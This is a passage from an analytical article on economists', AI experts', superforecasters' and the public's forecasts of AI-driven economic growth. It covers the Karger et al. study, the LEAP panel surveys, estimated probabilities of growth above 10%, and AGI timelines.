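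The economists expect productivity to grow faster in the later period than in the earlier one, but GDP to grow at the same rate. This is probably partly because they expect fewer people to work. Their median forecast for the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one falls from 61.0% at the start of 2030 to 58.3% at the start of 2050, or to 55.0% in the rapid scenario.

Forecasts of labour productivity, or output per hour worked, support this reading. For 2045–2049, the median economist expected labour productivity to grow by 2.5% a year unconditionally and 4.0% in the rapid scenario. The difference is 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point for GDP growth. These medians come from separate questions about slightly different parts of the economy, so they do not have to add up, but they suggest that GDP growth alone understates how much the economists think very capable AI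 would change production.

### Official forecasts and the postwar boom

Karger and colleagues compared the economists' forecast of 2.5% growth for 2025–2029 with nine others, including those of the Congressional Budget Office, the International Monetary Fund and Goldman Sachs. Eight of the nine were between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the White House budget office's was 2.8%.

The difference is larger for 2045–2049. The economists forecast 2.5% growth, about a percentage point above the two other forecasts of 1.3% and 1.6%. So although the economists' forecast is similar to recent growth, it is well above what official forecasters expect for the middle of the century.

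AI may not explain all of this. In the slow scenario, the economists expected 2.0% growth in both periods. For 2025–2029, that matches the official forecasts almost exactly, so the extra half point in their unconditional forecast could plausibly come from their hopes for AI. But for 2045–2049, even their slow-scenario forecast is 0.4 to 0.7 points above the other two. Either they expect AI to become important by then even if progress is slow up to 2030, or they are more optimistic about the long run for other reasons.

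The US economy has previously matched the 3.5% annual growth that economists expect in the rapid scenario. According to Karger and colleagues, the last ten-year period with faster growth was 1992–2001. Growth averaged 4.06% a year during the postwar boom, though the gains per person could be larger in the rapid scenario.

If growth moved steadily from the earlier period's rate to the later one's, real GDP in 2050 would be $54.7 trillion in the rapid scenario and $43.7 trillion in the unconditional forecast. The 25% difference is about as much as the US economy grew from 2016 to the time of the study. The study has no growth forecasts for the years between 2030 and 2044, so these totals assume that nothing unusual happens in that period.

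### Who was willing to spend eight hours on it

When the study came out, *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment*, a post on the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution, predicted that the results would remain "the best set of estimates we have" for some time. The post's author had not yet read the whole paper. It is still hard to name a better source for economists' views, because the Clark Center's polls give no growth rates.

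The superforecaster who writes the blog Bayesian Investor was much more critical. In a similar survey by the same institute in February 2026, the blogger forecast that the US economy would grow by 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, making it more than 250 times as large. The blogger expected to disagree with the average participant but was "still shocked by the extent of the disagreement", and thought many of the study's forecasts would prove about ten times too low.

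One explanation from the blogger Bayesian Investor is that the wrong AI experts took part. The invitation lists for AI companies had 2,209 names, including some duplicates, and only 30 of these people completed the survey. The blogger suspects that the employees who saw the least impact from AI were the ones willing to take time away from their work, and thinks a typical AI expert would have forecast five or ten times higher growth for 2050.

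This worry is reasonable, and reweighting cannot settle it. Karger and colleagues reweighted only the economists' responses, and they say the other groups' results describe the participants and not necessarily the wider populations. They also accept that their sample may have missed the people in the industry who expect the fastest progress.

But there is little evidence about which way the bias goes. An eight-hour survey about AI could also attract people who think AI is unusually important. And the researchers found little difference between the main study's economic forecasts and those of a separate panel, which had 126 AI experts. The median AI expert on that panel expected 6.0% growth around 2050 in the rapid scenario, compared with 5.3% in the main study. The panel recruited from many of the same kinds of companies, so it could share some of the bias, but its result makes it less likely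 that the main study's forecast was low because of which 52 people happened to answer.

The most obvious gap in the sample of economists is at the top of the profession. Karger and colleagues call the sample "69 leading economists", but only two came from the group they had set aside for well-known economists. About 10% of participants had more than 10,000 citations, compared with 26% of those on the invitation list. The researchers reply that the sample still includes many established economists. Among participants, 45% had at least 16 years of experience, 58% had at least 1,000 citations and 37% had published in one of the five most prestigious journals.

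When the researchers gave more weight to experienced and North American participants, the growth forecasts for the rapid scenario fell. If famous economists resemble their experienced colleagues, including more of them would probably have made the results more cautious. This is only weak evidence, because the researchers did not weight by citations or reputation.

### Whether the graphs held the forecasts down

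The survey showed respondents a graph of past growth when it asked for their forecasts. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. Karger and colleagues say one possible reason the forecasts are lower than those of some people in the AI industry is that respondents "over-anchored to historical data". Bayesian Investor also blames over-reliance on the most obvious historical growth rates.

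Every respondent saw the graph of historical data, so the study cannot show how much it affected their answers. Withholding the graph from half of them would have allowed a comparison.

The graph probably influenced the economists least, because they would have known that the US economy usually grows by 2–3% a year. It could have had more influence on the public, whose median forecast of 2.4% for 2025–2029 is the same as the latest value on the graph. Starting from 2.4% and adjusting a little is a mistake only if AI makes past growth a poor guide, which is the point in dispute. The graph could have made respondents give too much weight to the past, but the forecasts alone do not show that it did.

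Some respondents were also willing to forecast higher growth than any shown on the graph. In the rapid scenario, a quarter of the AI experts forecast growth of 10% or more for the later period. Anchoring could still have lowered many people's forecasts by a percentage point or two, but it seems unlikely to explain why the economists' median was 3.5% rather than, say, 20%.

### What the rapid scenario left open

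Each scenario combines progress in software with progress in robotics, but the two may not advance together. A respondent who expected AI in 2030 to outperform every programmer and paralegal, but robots to still struggle in an unfamiliar kitchen, had to decide whether "moderate" or "rapid" was the better description overall. The economists' 14% for the rapid scenario could therefore be lower than the probability they would give to AI surpassing people at mental work, whatever happens in robotics.

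Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people who chose the same scenario may have had different kinds of AI in mind. They think the effect was limited, because the written explanations showed that respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

This is a good reply to the objection that everyone was imagining something different. But if many respondents assumed that robots would lag behind, their growth forecasts of 3.3% and 3.5% apply to an economy in which AI is weaker at physical work than the rapid scenario says. The forecasts would then be poor evidence that economists expect only 3.5% growth even when robots can do nearly every job in a factory.

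The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so different respondents might have imagined anything from AI that only just meets the description to AI far beyond it. Karger and colleagues mention this too, and add that three levels of progress may not capture the most extreme expectations about AI.

The scenarios end in 2030, which is their largest gap for the 2045–2049 forecasts, because respondents had to make their own assumptions about fifteen or more years of further progress. One economist expected AI to reach the "rapid" level by 2050 in every scenario, with only the timing different. Bayesian Investor expected AI and robots to replace most human labour in the 2030s under both moderate and rapid progress. Someone who thinks this way will give similar 2045–2049 forecasts for both scenarios, so the difference between them will be a poor measure of advanced AI's economic effect.

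Other participants may have assumed, as Bayesian Investor suggests many did, that AI would advance rapidly until 2030 and then stop, which would spare them from making unusual forecasts for later years. The survey did not ask what respondents assumed about AI after 2030, so this is a guess. A question about AI capabilities in 2045 would have made the long-run forecasts much easier to interpret.

Bayesian Investor also doubts that capability and adoption can be separated over such a long time. If AI could set up and run new companies, its spread would not depend on existing firms adopting it slowly, as in the usual account. The study's scenarios leave respondents free to assume this, but the blogger suspects that most of them did not consider how very capable AI would affect its own spread. The objection matters little for 2025–2029, since the blogger expected AI's economic effects to become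 obvious only around early 2030.

### Difficult questions and distant answers

The questions were hard for people without training in economics or statistics. Thinking Aides criticizes the study for asking the public to predict the views of an imaginary panel of experts, and on some questions the view of its median member, while paying them much less than the economists. The post also argues that removing inconsistent answers from such a group favors people who are good at statistics.

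This complaint has some support. The growth results include 64 of the 69 economists but only 261 of the 401 members of the public, partly because the researchers did not invite the public to correct their answers. The public's median comes from the two-thirds who gave consistent numbers and may not represent what Americans in general expect. This problem is much smaller for the economists and superforecasters.

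No participant in any group had a financial incentive to forecast 2050 accurately. Experts were paid for their time and could win a prize for a good explanation, however realistic their forecasts were. A prize for explanations encourages people to think, but it may also reward a cautious, well-sourced argument over an unusual one that is correct. A reward for accuracy about growth in 2045–2049 could not be paid until 2050, and some participants would have died by then.

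Karger and colleagues argue that the forecasts are precise enough that people can eventually test which group was most accurate. Forecasts for the earlier growth period can be checked in 2030. The scenario forecasts will be harder to judge, because only one of the three scenarios can best match the world at the end of that year. If the imagined panel would choose "moderate", there will be no way to test the 3.3% forecast for rapid progress.

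## How likely economists think growth far above trend is

Economists' median forecast for 2045–2049 was 3.5% growth if AI progress is rapid. Their 90th percentiles are a better guide to how likely they think much faster growth is. The median 90th percentile was 7.0%. An economist who gives that answer sees a 10% chance of growth above 7%, and so at most a 10% chance of growth above 10%. A more exact estimate requires an assumption about how the economist's remaining probability is spread above 7%.

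### A survey from before the AI debate

In *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018) estimated how fast output per person would grow over the rest of the century. They were interested mainly in climate change, since a richer world would probably emit more. They compared a statistical model of past growth with a survey of 16 leading economic experts. According to ScienceBlog's *We may be underestimating future economic growth and its potential climate effects*, the forecasts covered the world, the United States, China and three groups of countries sorted by income, each for 2010–2050 and 2010–2100.

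Christensen and colleagues' main estimate for the world up to 2100 was median growth in income per person of 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If the possible growth rates follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, there is about a two-thirds chance that growth will be between 1.0% and 3.2% a year. Over ninety years, income per person would rise to 2.4 times its starting level at the bottom of that range, 6.5 times at the median and 17 times at the top. The researchers concluded that existing forecasts had substantially understated the uncertainty.

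Even this wide range implies that very fast growth throughout the century is unlikely. If the forecast follows a normal curve with these values, the chance that growth averages more than 5% is about 0.4%, and the chance that it averages more than 10% is practically zero.

However, a ninety-year average can hide a boom. If output per person grew 2% a year for eighty years and then 30% a year for ten, the average would be 4.8%. So an expert could be confident the average would stay below 5% without having considered such a decade.

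Davidson derived a chance of explosive growth of either 9% or far below 1% from this survey. The lower figure, which Davidson prefers, is a reasonable guess about what the 16 respondents believed, but they answered before the recent advances in AI, so their answers are weak evidence of what economists think now.

### From three quantiles to a probability

The study by Karger and colleagues has the same problem over a much shorter period. The economists' median 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for growth in 2025–2029 under rapid AI progress were 1.2%, 3.3% and 5.5%. The simplest way to estimate the chance of growth above 10% is to fit a normal curve to these three numbers.

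On a normal curve, the 10th and 90th percentiles are each 1.28 standard deviations from the middle, so the distance between them gives the standard deviation:

(5.5 − 1.2) ÷ (2 × 1.28) ≈ 1.68 percentage points

Growth of 10% is 6.7 points above the median, or about 4 standard deviations:

(10 − 3.3) ÷ 1.68 ≈ 4.0

Under a normal distribution, the probability of an outcome that high is about 0.003%. The same calculation for 2045–2049, using 1.0%, 3.5% and 7.0%, gives about 0.3%.

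These estimates are very fragile and could change several hundredfold depending on which 66 economists answered. The 95% confidence interval for the economists' median 90th-percentile growth forecast for 2025–2029 runs from 4.8% to 6.5%. The chance of growth above 10% would be about one in a million at the bottom of that interval and about 600 in a million at the top.

The normal curve also gives strange results for the unconditional forecast. Fitted to the economists' median quantiles of 1.0%, 2.5% and 4.0%, it makes growth above 10% less likely than one in ten billion. But the same economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average, and 14% of the 3 in 100,000 chance under that scenario is already about 4 in a million, so the two curves cannot both be right. A forecast that combines a likely ordinary future with an unlikely unusual one does not follow a single normal curve, and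 the unusual future barely affects three quantiles near the middle.

### Two ways of combining forecasts

The calculation so far uses the median answer for each quantile, as Karger and colleagues did for their main results. They also produced a pooled distribution by fitting a normal curve to each person's three quantiles and then averaging the curves.

The choice can matter a lot. Suppose two economists each give 2%, 3% and 4% as their quantiles, and a third gives 6%, 10% and 14%. The median of each quantile is 2%, 3% and 4%, so the third economist has no effect, and growth above 10% looks impossible. In the pooled distribution, the third economist's 50% chance of growth above 10% has a weight of one third, so the pooled chance is about 17%.

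The pooled distribution gives a more natural answer than the medians to how likely economists think growth above 10% is. Its probability of such growth is the average of the probabilities from each economist's curve, so it reflects the whole group, including its disagreements, while the medians describe a typical economist.

Karger and colleagues designed the pooled distribution, which averages the forecasters' curves, to show disagreement. It is not necessarily a good estimate of the true chance. They cite research showing that this kind of averaging gives a badly calibrated result even if every forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events they call 10% likely happen 10% of the time. They use the medians for their headline forecasts because they expect these to be more accurate.

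For 2025–2029 under rapid progress, the pooled 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for growth were 1.21%, 3.38% and 6.42%. The first two are almost the same as the economists' median answers of 1.2% and 3.3%, but the 90th percentile is nearly a percentage point higher than the median answer. For 2045–2049, the pooled 90th percentile is 8.43%, compared with 7.0% for the typical economist. The economists evidently disagree more about the upper end of the growth range than about the lower end.

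### The share above 10%

The chart of pooled distributions in the study by Karger and colleagues gives the share of each group's probability that lies above 10% growth.

| Group | 2025–2029, unconditional | 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 2045–2049, unconditional | 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| AI experts | 0.0% | 3.5% | 1.4% | 10.4% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0% | 3.4% | 0.4% | 5.6% |
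| General public | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 7.4% |

If AI progress is rapid, economists on average see about a 1 in 20 chance that US growth will average more than 10% a year in 2045–2049. Five years of 10% growth would make the economy 61% larger. AI experts put the chance about twice as high. The superforecasters' estimate is close to the economists' for 2045–2049 but more than double it for 2025–2029, although the two groups' median growth forecasts for 2025–2029 differed by only 0.4 percentage points.

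The AI experts' 10.4% looks too low. A quarter of them gave a median of 10% or more for 2045–2049 in the rapid scenario, so each of them saw at least a 50% chance of growth at or above 10%. If everyone counts equally, they alone should contribute about 12.5 percentage points to the pooled probability. Karger and colleagues describe leaving out respondents whose curves contradict each other and giving more weight to people who think the rapid scenario is likely, which may explain the difference. The paper also puts the AI experts' pooled 90th percentile at 10% growth in both periods, but this can only be true of the later one, because only 3.5% of the probability is above 10% in 2025–2029.

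In the rapid scenario, the economists also gave a 3.5% chance to the economy shrinking over 2025–2029, more than twice the chance they gave to growth above 10%. Part of this comes from the symmetry of the normal curve, which matches a long upper tail with a long lower one. But some economists were thinking of real disasters. One wrote that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, possibly leading to large-scale conflict or the misuse of bioweapons.

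### A few optimists, or the choice of curve

For the economists' 2025–2029 forecast under rapid progress, the pooled probability is 1.5%, several hundred times the 0.003% from the median quantiles. Two other calculations help explain the difference.

| Method | Chance of growth above 10% |
|---|---|
| Median quantiles, one normal curve | 0.003% |
| Pooled quantiles, one normal curve | 0.06% |
| Median quantiles, one heavy-tailed curve | 0.7% |
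| Pooled distribution, averaging everyone's normal curves | 1.5% |

Replacing the median quantiles with the slightly wider pooled ones raises the chance about twentyfold, to 0.06%. The rest of the rise to 1.5% comes from a minority of economists whose forecasts were much higher than the others'.

This minority is small. An economist at the upper quartile on all three answers would have given about 2.6%, 4.5% and 7.0%. A normal curve fitted to those answers implies only a 0.07% chance of growth above 10%. Most of the pooled 1.5% probability must therefore come from the top quarter of the group, who would need to give such growth an average probability of about 6% if everyone else gave it almost none.

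The 1.5% could come from even fewer people. If the chart's 63 economists counted equally, one who was certain of growth above 10% would add 1.6 percentage points. The reweighting makes this worse, because the economist with the largest weight counts for 6.1% of the total. If that economist alone saw a 25% chance of growth above 10%, this would account for the entire 1.5%, before any adjustment for how likely they thought the rapid scenario was.

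More economists contribute to the tail for 2045–2049. A quarter of the economists put their 90th percentile at 10% or higher in the rapid scenario, meaning each saw at least a 10% chance of growth that fast. Together they account for at least 2.5 of the 5.0 percentage points, so the tail does not depend on one or two unusual answers.

The choice of curve affects the estimated probabilities about as much as the optimists do. The heavy-tailed curve in the table is a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve that makes extreme outcomes more likely than the normal curve does. Statisticians often use such curves for things like stock returns, where very large moves are more common than a normal curve predicts. It fits the 10th and 90th percentiles of 1.2% and 5.5% exactly as well as the normal curve does, but it puts the chance of growth above 10% at 0.7%, more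 than 200 times the normal curve's estimate.

The three quantiles don't show which curve is closer to what an economist believes. Many arguments for very fast growth involve a change in how the economy works rather than an unusually good run of ordinary years, which is some reason to prefer a heavier tail, at least on the upper side. A normal curve poorly describes the belief of one respondent, who wrote that rapid AI progress creates "a genuine upside tail" through faster innovation and more automation, while costly changes inside firms could also hold growth down.

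Karger and colleagues fitted a normal curve to each respondent's forecasts, so their pooled figures also depend on this choice. If most economists' beliefs had heavier tails, the pooled chance for 2025–2029 could plausibly be around 2% instead of 1.5%. The pooled chance would change proportionally less than the typical economist's figure, because much of it comes from respondents whose central forecasts were already high.

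### The chance across all scenarios

The rapid-scenario figures assume that AI progress is rapid, which the economists thought fairly unlikely. The overall chance of growth above 10% has two parts:

overall chance = (chance of rapid progress × chance of growth above 10% if progress is rapid) + (chance of slower progress × chance of growth above 10% if progress is slower)

The economists gave rapid progress an average probability of 14%, so the first part is 0.14 × 1.5%, or about 0.2%, for 2025–2029 and 0.14 × 5.0%, or 0.7%, for 2045–2049.

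Multiplying averages like this can overstate the chance of fast growth if the people who expect the fastest growth also think rapid progress least likely. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 1% chance and growth above 10% a 20% chance if it happens, while another gives 27% and 0%. Multiplying their averages gives 14% × 10%, or 1.4%, but their own overall chances are 0.2% and 0%, which average 0.1%. The weighting that Karger and colleagues describe avoids this error because it gives people who think rapid progress unlikely less weight in the rapid-scenario pool.

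The second part is harder to estimate because respondents gave only a middle value for the slow and moderate scenarios. The unconditional figure should include both parts, so one can compare the first part with that figure instead.

| Group | 2025–2029, rapid part alone | 2025–2029, unconditional | 2045–2049, rapid part alone | 2045–2049, unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
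| AI experts | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| General public | 0.4% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.8% |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the part is larger than the whole, which can't happen if the probabilities are consistent. The most likely reason is again the normal curve, whose tails are too thin to include a small chance of a very different future. People may also have given unconditional ranges that were too narrow for their own views about AI. Either way, the unconditional figures probably understate the chance these groups would give very fast growth if they worked it out scenario by scenario.

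Only the economists' answers for 2045–2049 are consistent with each other. Their unconditional probability of growth above 10% is 0.9%, which leaves about 0.2 percentage points for the slow and moderate scenarios. This implies about a 0.2% chance of such growth if progress is slow or moderate. That may be too low, since moderate progress up to 2030 could still lead to very capable AI by 2045. The two scenarios have a combined probability of 86%, so even a 1% chance of such growth in them would raise the overall probability to about 1.6%.

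A reasonable estimate is that economists, on average, give about a 0.2% chance that US growth will average more than 10% a year in 2025–2029, and a 1–2% chance for 2045–2049. The typical economist gives a lower chance, because the optimists raise the average so much. Most of these economists therefore do not appear to believe there is a 1-in-10 chance of such growth, although a median forecast of 2.5% would be compatible with one.

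### What the 10% cap hides

Karger and colleagues winsorized growth rates at 10% when they calculated the pooled distributions, meaning they treated any higher rate as exactly 10%. This stops a few extreme forecasts from dominating measures of spread. The researchers note that some experts expected growth well above the cap. Winsorizing doesn't change the share above 10%, but it counts growth of 12% and growth of 30% as the same outcome.

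A single probability for growth above 10% covers very different outcomes, which matters for the debate about explosive growth. Sustained growth of 12% would be extraordinary for the United States, but China grew about that fast in the fastest years of its development. No large economy has ever sustained 30%. An economist who gives a 5% chance to growth above 10% might think nearly all of that probability belongs to growth of 10–15%, or might expect growth to rise far higher if it reaches 10% at all.

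The cap also distorts comparisons of uncertainty. In the rapid scenario for 2045–2049, the middle half of the AI experts' median forecasts ran from 3.1% to 10.0%, compared with 3.0% to 4.5% for the economists. Yet the pooled standard deviation is 2.5 points for the AI experts and 2.7 for the economists, which makes the AI experts look slightly more certain.

*The Social Cost of Carbon*, a climate study that included its own expert survey on long-run growth, is a precedent for limiting the tails. Its appendix explains why the researchers cut off the extremes of a statistical forecast reaching up to 300 years ahead, where the range of possible growth becomes very wide. This is sensible when the extremes are a side effect of the model, but less helpful for finding out how seriously people take them.

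The individual quantiles provide limited information about growth above the cap. A quarter of the AI experts put their 90th percentile for 2045–2049 at 15.9% or higher in the rapid scenario, so the group's equally weighted average probability of growth that high is at least 2.5%. The upper quartile of 90th-percentile forecasts was 11.9% for superforecasters and 11.1% for the public. It was exactly 10.0% for the economists, so their quartiles provide no information about higher rates.

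Under rapid progress, the economists' average probability that growth will average 30% in 2045–2049 cannot exceed the 5.0% they gave to growth above 10%, and it is probably far lower. This limit does not apply to a single year of explosive growth, which the five-year average would dilute, or to the years from 2030 to 2044.

### Why small probabilities are hard to measure

All of these estimates rely on respondents' 10th and 90th percentiles, which many respondents seem not to have thought about carefully. Karger and colleagues found that some people's unconditional and rapid-scenario curves contradicted each other. For example, someone who gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects median growth of 10% if it happens must see at least a 20% chance of growth at or above 10% overall, so their unconditional 90th percentile cannot be 4%.

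For growth in 2045–2049, the researchers found similar contradictions in the answers of 16% of economists, 13% of AI experts, 9% of superforecasters and 41% of the public. They note that a badly fitting curve could also produce these contradictions. But the survey's consistency checks used only the middle forecasts, so the researchers did not ask anyone to reconsider a range that was too narrow.

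Round numbers are another problem. The quartiles of the economists' 90th percentiles for 2045–2049 in the rapid scenario were 5%, 7% and 10%, which suggests that many rounded their answers. Rounding 8.5% up to 10% barely changes the answer's meaning, but for an economist whose other quantiles were 1.0% and 3.5%, it would raise the chance of growth above 10%, estimated with a normal curve, from about 1.3% to 3.2%.

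Surveys could distinguish fast growth from explosive growth by asking directly for separate probabilities of growth above 10%, 15% and 30%. Respondents would still have to judge whether a very unlikely outcome has a probability of 0.1%, 1% or 3%, and even the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were not fully consistent about such small probabilities.

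## Repeated joint panels and the forecasters' record so far

The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked directly how likely very fast growth was. From June to October 2022, its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Williams counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, which is probably right, because the organisers' breakdown of the experts adds up to 80: 32 specialists in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate.

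No expert took part as an economist, though some may have had training in economics. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about advanced AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts were therefore probably more open to the idea of explosive growth than specialists in general.

### Growth above 15% in the 2022 tournament

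The growth question was "By 2100, will the global real GDP in a year ever exceed 115% of ..." Participants could change their answers until 31 October 2022. In a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023, the organisers repeated the question and also asked about the same threshold by 2070. The table shows the median answers, with the number of respondents in brackets.

| Group | Tournament, by 2100 | Follow-up, by 2100 | Follow-up, by 2070 |
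|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34) | 3% (78) | 3.8% (78) |
| All experts | 16.9% (10) | 10% (58) | 16% (58) |
| AI specialists only | 25% (5) | 5% (23) | 15% (23) |

The tournament column covers only people who also took the follow-up survey. Among all experts who answered during the tournament, the median was 19%.

The superforecasters' answer hardly changed, and a reasonable number of people gave it. The experts' answers are much weaker evidence. The AI specialists' median fell from 25% to 5%, but the first figure is based on only five people's answers. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, early in the follow-up period, which if anything would have raised the later answers.

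For questions this far in the future, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, in which participants earn more if they correctly predict the forecasts of other skilled participants. The follow-up survey offered no such reward, and its participants did not discuss their answers in teams.

The median superforecaster in the follow-up also saw a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or that AI would transform the world about as much. If growth above 15% required such AI, the superforecasters' forecasts imply a roughly 30% chance of that growth if such AI arrived (3.8 ÷ 13). The same calculation gives 64% for all experts and 75% for the AI specialists. Dividing one median by another is crude, but the large difference suggests that the superforecasters doubted the economic effects of advanced AI as well as its arrival.

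Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. During the tournament, the superforecasters' estimates of when advanced AI would arrive moved closer to one another, while the AI specialists' estimates spread further apart.

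### A panel that answers every month

Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys largely the same people every month and so can show whether they change their minds. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public who answered that August and September. The experts were 97 policy researchers, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry.

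Economists are only about a fifth of LEAP's experts, so a median for all the experts mostly reflects other professions. But the economists who take part are well established. Of the 68 in the initial sample, 54 were professors and 30 worked at one of the top 50 economics institutions, and their median citation count was 2,200. This makes LEAP a useful check on the study by Karger and colleagues, which few famous economists completed.

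Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in LEAP's early forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. They also found that the vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of the warnings from the heads of AI companies.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report and an introductory post, *Introducing LEAP*, after critics found a mistake in how it had presented one LEAP question. Panellists had predicted how other people would judge AI progress, not how likely that progress was.

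### The February 2026 comparison

Between 9 February and 2 March 2026, LEAP's members answered a shorter version of the survey by Karger and colleagues, with the same three scenarios. The table compares the medians. LEAP's computer scientists are a separate group from its AI experts.

| Group | Chance of rapid scenario: main study | LEAP | Growth 2025–2029 if rapid: main study | LEAP | Growth 2045–2049 if rapid: main study | LEAP |
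|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 20% | 3.3% | 3.0% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| AI experts | 15% | 23% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Computer scientists | – | 15% | – | 5.0% | – | 5.5% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% | 3.7% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| General public | 19% | 20% | 3.5% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 5.0% |

The median LEAP economist thought rapid progress was twice as likely as the median economist in the main study did, but both groups' unconditional forecast for 2025–2029 was 2.5%. For 2045–2049, the LEAP economists' unconditional forecast was 3.0%, half a percentage point higher.

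Only a large change in beliefs about AI would move these medians much. The economists in the main study expected growth in 2025–2029 to be 1.3 percentage points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one adds only about 0.13 points to expected growth (0.10 × 1.3). A forecaster who rounds to the nearest half point could make that change and still report 2.5%.

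A higher chance of rapid progress should have more effect on the upper end of a forecast, and the two surveys do differ there. The LEAP economists' median 90th percentile for 2025–2029, across all scenarios, was 5.0%, compared with 4.0% in the main study. Their 10th percentile was lower, at 0.6% compared with 1.0%, so they were less certain in both directions.

The computer scientists' median probability of rapid AI progress was lower than the LEAP economists', but they expected much faster growth if it happened, and a quarter of them forecast 9.3% or more for 2025–2029. Their higher forecasts must therefore come from greater optimism about the economy, not about AI.

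Karger and colleagues offer two possible reasons why LEAP's experts thought rapid progress was more likely. The two samples contained different people, and many respondents to the main study had seen less recent AI progress because it began collecting answers in October 2025. Some panellists may also have repeated the numbers they gave when asked earlier about other people's judgements. Nobody has distinguished between these explanations, so the doubling is not good evidence that economists as a whole changed their minds over the winter.

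### Expectations about AI in spring 2026

LEAP gives better evidence that people changed their minds when the same people answered the same question twice. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

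The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and nearly caught up with them. Level 8 does not imply explosive growth, since electricity did not bring it. But the experts also gave a 24% chance to level 9 and an 11% chance to level 10, the level of the rise of humans. These high ratings are hard to reconcile with a growth forecast of about 3%, unless people expect much of AI's impact to come outside GDP or before 2045.

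The same survey included a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as commercially available AI that can outperform 90th-percentile professionals at 90% or more of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

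The median estimate of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the experts think is 80% likely. Their overall probability of AGI is therefore about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, passing 50% in the late 2050s. The definition also includes AI that costs up to five times as much as equivalent human labour. At that price, most employers would have little reason to replace anyone, and the effect on growth could come years after AGI arrives.

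Some of the panel's short-term expectations soon looked too low. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, based on the time a human expert would need. AI could complete tasks of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the expected increase had happened with more than seven months of the year left.

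### Growth in richer and poorer countries

LEAP asked its panel about economic growth again between 16 June and 7 July 2026. Panellists forecast annualised real GDP growth in 2050 for advanced economies and for emerging and developing ones, under different levels of AI progress by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow 5% a year if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. An economy doubles in size in about 14 years at 5% growth and in about 35 years at 2%.

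The median expert also saw a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies would grow at least 10% in 2050 under rapid progress. In February, the corresponding forecast from LEAP's experts was a one-in-ten chance that the United States would grow at least 8.6% in 2045–2049, with a median of 5.0%. The central forecast therefore looks unchanged and the upper end somewhat higher, although the questions covered different countries and slightly different periods. The median expert gave rapid progress a 20% chance in February, so this scenario would add about two percentage points to the overall probability of growth of at least 10% (0.20 × 10%).

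The institute's 5% is the median across all the experts. The median for economists alone would probably be lower and the median for AI experts higher, since their February medians for the United States were 4.0% and 6.0%, respectively.

For emerging and developing economies, the median expert expected growth of about 6% under rapid AI progress, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 11%. These economies grew 4.4% in 2025 and nearly 6% a year in the 2000s, so the median forecast is close to a rate they have already reached. Some panellists argued that AI could close off the usual path to development, in which workers move from low-productivity to high-productivity jobs. Others thought robots might bring manufacturing back to rich countries.

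The two medians imply world growth of between 5% and 6% in 2050, whatever weight each group of countries gets. That is nearly twice the recent world rate but about a fifth of the 30% threshold.

Panellists also estimated how much AI is worth to its users. The median expert and superforecaster thought the average American chatbot user would want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, rising to $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. GDP includes what people pay for a service but not any extra value they get from it, so someone can forecast modest GDP growth and still believe that AI will make people much better off.

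### Underestimated progress in AI

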